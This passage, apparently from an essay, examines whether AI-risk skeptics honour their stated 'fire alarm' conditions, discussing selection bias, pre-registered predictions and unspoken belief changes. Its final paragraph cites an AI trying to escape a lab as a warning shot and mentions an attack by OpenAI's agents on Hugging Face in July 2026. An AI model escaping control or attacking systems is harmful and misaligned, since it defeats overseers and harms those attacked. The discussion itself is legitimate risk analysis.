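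The extinction statement of May 2023 did part of what a fire alarm does, because hundreds of experts could see one another's names on it. But a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense would also have to make it clear to everyone that it was time to act. The statement didn't do that, and at the end of 2024 as many AI researchers wanted faster progress as wanted slower progress.

### What the reversals leave out

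Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter are well known as skeptics partly because they changed their minds. Suppose 60 skeptics state conditions that machines later meet, and 15 of them change their views. Journalists interview those 15 and report their earlier statements, but nobody looks up the other 45. A reader who sees only the 15 will think skeptics always keep their word, although only a quarter did. Someone who collected only the skeptics who held most firmly to their views would make the opposite mistake.

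The remedy is to record the conditions before anyone knows the results. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking machine-learning researchers what their personal fire alarms were and what they were confident AI would not do within some number of years, then following up. Another reader wanted to ask how much notice each alarm would give. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration similarly asked 22 people how much particular results by 2030 would change their views. Those answers will be a better test of sincerity than any of the cases here, though they come from a small group chosen for its disagreements.

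People's public statements can also differ from what they think. Hofstadter's magazine articles did not show how frightened he was in 2014. The students in Latané and Darley's experiments could all have been worried while looking calm, and a skeptic surrounded by calm colleagues may behave the same way. Some skeptics who seemed unmoved in 2023 may have raised their estimates without saying so.

Even when a person's estimate is known, how they will act on it is not certain. Bengio cites the physicist Leo Szilard's account of a disagreement with Enrico Fermi in 1939 about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi gave it a 10% chance and thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. A skeptic who goes from 5% to 32% because a machine passed her test might similarly say nothing in public,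 and an observer could wrongly conclude that she hadn't changed her estimate.

Finally, a condition about AI's abilities may have little to do with its danger. Suppose the same skeptic thinks that human-level AI, if it is near, has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If her estimate of the chance that it is near rises from 5% to 32%, the risk she assigns to such a catastrophe rises from 0.05% to 0.32%. She has done what she said she would and still thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely.

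Testing whether someone who doubts that AI is dangerous was sincere requires them to have said what AI behavior would change their mind. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* calls an event involving such behavior a warning shot and gives the example of an AI trying to break out of a lab. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was fairly close to that. LeCun had named no such event in his interview with Griffiths, so his reaction to the attack can't show whether he would have kept his word.
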